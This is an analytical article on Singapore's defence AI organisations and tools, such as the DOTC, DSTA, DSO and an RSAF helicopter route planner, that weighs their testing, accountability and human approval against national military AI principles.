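A job board listed a notice for a senior AI developer under the Digital Ops-Tech Centre's name. The developer leads a team of juniors who make AI products for the SAF, agrees the intended result with the service that wants the product, and oversees data preparation. The duties also include monitoring "operational products", so the centre either has software in use or expects to.

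MINDEF's *Principal AI Engineer* describes a more senior post that mainly involves coordination. The engineer draws up AI strategies for several "Centres of Excellence", which are probably AI teams elsewhere in the SAF, and checks that their projects fit the overall plan. The engineer also advises on validating models and organises code so that other units can reuse it. For instance, if one service had trained a model to recognise ships, another could adapt it instead of starting again. The AI Centre may therefore have contributed to systems that carry another unit's name. That would help explain why it has no public projects, though secrecy could explain it just as well.

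The centre's head, Shawn Kan, has named safe, reliable and robust AI as one of its main concerns, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025). GovInsider's undated profile *Ong Mei Xi, Deputy Director AI Lab, Digital and Intelligence Service* mentions an "AI Lab" in the DIS that pilots AI projects for military operations. The lab could be a forerunner of the AI Centre, a part of it or a separate team.

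### Terrain tools and computer vision at Exercise Wallaby

In its fact sheet on Exercise Wallaby 2025, MINDEF listed three ways the DIS would use digital tools to improve intelligence work. One was having software developers work beside intelligence analysts, which matches the DOTC's account of its own deployment. The other two were geospatial tools, which analyse terrain and run virtual simulations, and computer vision models on unmanned platforms. MINDEF credited both to the service as a whole, so they could have come from the AI Centre, the DOTC, another DIS unit or a supplier.

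The vision models were meant to "detect and classify objects of interest". MINDEF did not describe the method, but object detectors generally work in the same way. Developers train a model on pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. The trained model then draws boxes around likely objects in each video frame and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms.

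False alarms can overwhelm an analyst when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone records 1,000 frames and only 10 show a vehicle. A detector that catches nine of the 10 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990 produces about 59 alerts, of which only nine are right. MINDEF has not published detection or false alarm rates for the DIS models, so outsiders cannot tell how much work they save.

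The army's command post used similar techniques at the same exercise. An SAF colonel quoted in The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025) said that drones of several sizes sent information back to the post, where software used computer vision, data analytics and AI to help planners understand the situation and then proposed a course of action. The software therefore supported both sensemaking and decision-making, but the colonel did not say who built it.

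### DSTA and DSO

DSTA and its partners were building this kind of software before the DOTC existed. DSTA (2019) says engineers from the Defence Technology Community made decision-support applications for finding and striking targets for Exercise Forging Sabre in 2019. Two years later, the SAF developed the exercise's command and control system with DSTA's support, according to MINDEF's *SAF Harnesses Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (2021).

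The agency's current work for the Army includes systems for command posts, vehicle crews and individual soldiers. DSTA's *Pushing Boundaries with Strengthened Ops-Tech Partnership* (2024) describes three systems to which DSTA engineers added features at Exercise Wallaby that year. The Next Generation Army Command and Control Information System uses commercial technologies and algorithms to help planners prepare for battle together. DSTA wrote its software in-house. Crews of the Hunter armoured fighting vehicle can use ARTEMIS, a suite of command and control applications, to plan missions and receive updates on the battle. Soldier C3 lets soldiers on the ground exchange information quickly to coordinate their movements.

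DSTA's sensemaking work includes the Tactical 3D Mapping Analysis Platform (TACMAP), which joins thousands of aerial photographs into one 3D map. In 2025 it mapped an area 25 times larger than before in an hour, according to DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025), which does not give the size of either area. The photographs came from drones that one operator can control as a formation. Chan credited "DSTA and DSO" with the swarm trial and its rapid 3D maps. TACMAP and the DIS terrain tools do related jobs, but neither DSTA nor MINDEF has said whether they are connected.

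The agency also developed Gaia, a generative AI assistant that helps MINDEF and SAF staff find information and write reports, as the Straits Times journalist Ng Wei Kai (2025) reported in *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF*. Gaia overlaps more with the DOTC's work on everyday digital tools than the battlefield systems do.

DSO's role is mainly research. At Wallaby in 2025, it joined DSTA and MINDEF's Future Systems and Technology Directorate, which manages the ministry's research and technology requirements, in evaluating new equipment and ways of fighting. Its best-documented AI project is the partnership with Mistral. Mistral says that MINDEF, DSTA and DSO are training its existing language models further and developing new mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many smaller networks, or "experts", but activate only a few for each piece of text, so they need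 less computation than their size suggests. AI Singapore helps adapt the models to local conditions. Mistral does not mention the DOTC or the AI Centre.

### Does the DOTC work with DSTA and DSO?

MINDEF's 2022 plan for the DOTC included partnership and staff rotations with the Defence Technology Community. According to a speech published by MINDEF (2023), the DIS was already working closely with DSTA, DSO and the defence company ST Engineering. In 2025, the ministry promised a partnership for SAFC4DC similar to the one planned for the DOTC.

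None of these statements mentions a joint project between the DOTC and either DSTA or DSO, and no such project appears to be public. MINDEF's long account of the DOTC in October 2024 doesn't mention DSTA or DSO. All three organisations had staff at Wallaby in 2025, but not necessarily on a joint project. DSTA's engineers were embedded with Army troops, while the DOTC's sat with intelligence analysts.

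Elsewhere in the SAF, developers from the air force and DSTA work together on Digitally-Aided Close Air Support, an application that replaces much of the radio conversation between ground troops and pilots before an air strike. The DOTC may have similar arrangements that it cannot discuss. Or it may have little need for them, because DSTA handles large systems tied to vehicles and weapons, while the DOTC's known products are web tools that a small team can maintain alone.

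### AI Singapore and the companies

The DIS also looked outside the defence sector for AI skills. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Centre opened, it signed an agreement with AI Singapore. According to MINDEF's *AI Singapore and the Digital and Intelligence Service Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), the DIS did so mainly because it had more and more data to analyse and wanted to keep up with research in universities and industry.

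Under the agreement, the DIS planned to use AI Singapore's 100 Experiments scheme and apprenticeship programme to apply techniques such as large language models and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Apprentices would work on DIS projects and might receive job offers, while DIS staff would take AI Singapore's courses. MINDEF named no project under the agreement and did not mention the DOTC. AI Singapore has since worked with the AI Centre, which now seems the natural unit to run the partnership.

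Company agreements are even harder to connect to either unit. At the inauguration of SAFC4DC, Ng listed arrangements with Google, Microsoft and others, but did not assign any of them to the DOTC or the AI Centre. He told the audience that the DIS should guide the SAF towards "the right tools for the appropriate task" and avoid wasting money on hype.

### The air force's helicopter planner

The Helicopter Decision Support System is a useful comparison because its developers have explained more about it than the DIS has about its own tools. Like the DOTC, RAiD is a software unit inside one of the services, and it has experience with command and control. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, credits RAiD with a platform that coordinates drones.

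Two or three route planners used to prepare a helicopter mission by hand. They studied contour lines on paper maps and took account of the weather and the positions of troops. This took two hours, and pilots sometimes missed the best time to fly. At Exercise Wallaby in October 2026, the new system cut planning to 20 minutes, as reported by Wong (2026), in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*. It works in three stages:

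1. Separate software agents each process the data from one domain. Wong does not list the domains, but terrain, weather and troop positions would be obvious candidates.
2. An "orchestrator" combines the agents' results and drafts a mission plan with suggested routes.
3. A person decides whether to approve the plan.

The second stage is the hardest to get right, because the best route for one agent may be the worst for another. A low valley might hide a helicopter from the enemy but fill with fog. The orchestrator needs a rule for weighing one danger against the other, and the developers have not published theirs. They call the system a "white box", meaning that its operators can see how it reached a proposal. A pilot could notice, for example, that it had given too little weight to the fog.

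The team's next priority is machine learning, which would let the system adjust its proposals based on the routes that aircrews accept, change or reject. This could capture experience that the developers never wrote down as rules. The system could also learn to propose the routes crews are used to, even when others are safer. If a tired crew accepts a poor route without looking closely, the system may count it as a good one. The developers will also have to keep the learned part transparent, which is harder than with fixed rules.

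### Are the plans better, or only faster?

A faster tool could improve missions even if its routes were no better than those drawn by hand, because a good plan is useless if it arrives after the weather has closed in. But the reported saving of 100 minutes measures only planning time. It doesn't show whether the routes are safe, since the system could save as much time by overlooking a power line.

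The trial was also very small. The air force had used the system on five flights by late October, and the team had improved it between flights, so no version had a long test. Even with an unchanged system, five successes would prove little. If one plan in four had a serious flaw, there would still be about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of five sound plans in a row.

A fuller test would give the same missions to crews using the software and to equally experienced crews working by hand. Pilots who did not know which method had produced each plan would then judge the plans on measures such as how long the route exposed the helicopter to enemy fire, how much fuel it needed, how close it came to obstacles, and how many errors they had to correct. The testers would count the time crews spent checking and correcting as part of the planning time. They would also need to try unfamiliar terrain and bad data,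 such as an outdated report of the enemy's position. The air force has not published such a comparison.

### Singapore's principles for military AI

Singapore does have general rules that bear on such tests. Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, announced "preliminary" guiding principles for AI in the defence establishment. Singapore later explained the four principles in a submission to the United Nations:

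- **Responsible:** a system needs a clearly defined use, and both its developers and its users are responsible for the outcomes.
- **Reliable:** developers should test a system to a level that suits its use, keep unintended bias low and make its output consistent.
- **Robust:** the design should allow for cyberattacks and attempts to deceive the AI, and developers should document their work well enough to help explain the system's behaviour.
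- **Safe:** the system should not endanger the vehicle or aircraft that carries it, or the people and equipment nearby.

The second principle would require much stricter tests for the helicopter planner than for an office tool, because a bad route can kill a crew. The third would cover an enemy feeding the system false troop positions. But the principles set no pass mark, such as a maximum error rate, and don't specify who decides what level of testing is suitable. Part of the answer may come from DSTA, which was working in 2025 with industry and researchers on ways to verify autonomous systems that use AI, according to GovInsider.

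Under the first principle, developers and users share responsibility, but an accident investigator would still have to decide how much belongs to the programmer who wrote the routing rule and how much to the officer who approved the route. Leong (2026), the top civil servant at MINDEF, addressed accountability more broadly at a symposium in July 2026. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, he said, "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must," and added that senior officials and commanders could not leave the problem to IT teams. He did not introduce a procedure for holding those people and institutions to account.

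### Is human approval enough when time is short?

In the same speech, Leong warned that AI and related technologies "compress decision timelines". This is the main worry about relying on human approval. Planners who spend two hours on a map learn the ground as they work, and two or three of them can catch one another's mistakes. An officer who receives a finished plan hasn't done that work and, with only a few minutes to review it, may look for obvious errors and approve the rest on trust. That approval is a weak check on the plan, even though it is legally valid.

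The air force would reply that automation gives people more time to think. If a crew still has two hours before take-off and the draft takes 20 minutes, they have 100 minutes left to examine the route and prepare for emergencies. Wong reports that the system is meant to free pilots and controllers for this kind of work. The white-box design should also make checking quicker, and helicopter pilots have an unusually strong reason to check because they will be on the flight.

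This reply is convincing only if the SAF uses the saved time for checking. Commanders under pressure may instead fly sooner or plan more missions. Human approval is also likely to work better for a route than for a computer vision alert, where an operator may have seconds to react and no explanation beyond a confidence score. The international standard is moving towards more than a human sign-off. A declaration endorsed by 40 states as of late February 2026, though not legally binding, supports "informed human agency" for people who develop and use military AI, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

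The SAF could measure how well approval works by inserting flawed plans into an exercise and counting how many the crews reject, first with plenty of time and then with little. The ordinary rejection rate would not be enough, because crews who approve every plan may have seen only good plans or may not be checking them. The SAF has not published results from such a test.

The DOTC has not said what test it uses for its AI, and it does not appear to have published any AI rule or test of its own. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the United Nations that the national principles guide how the country develops, tests and deploys "AI-enabled military systems". These principles probably cover software the DOTC writes for operations, but it is less clear whether they cover a photo library such as Pinpoint, which civilian agencies also use. A lighter test might suit such a library,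 because a wrong name on a photograph does far less harm than a wrong flight route.
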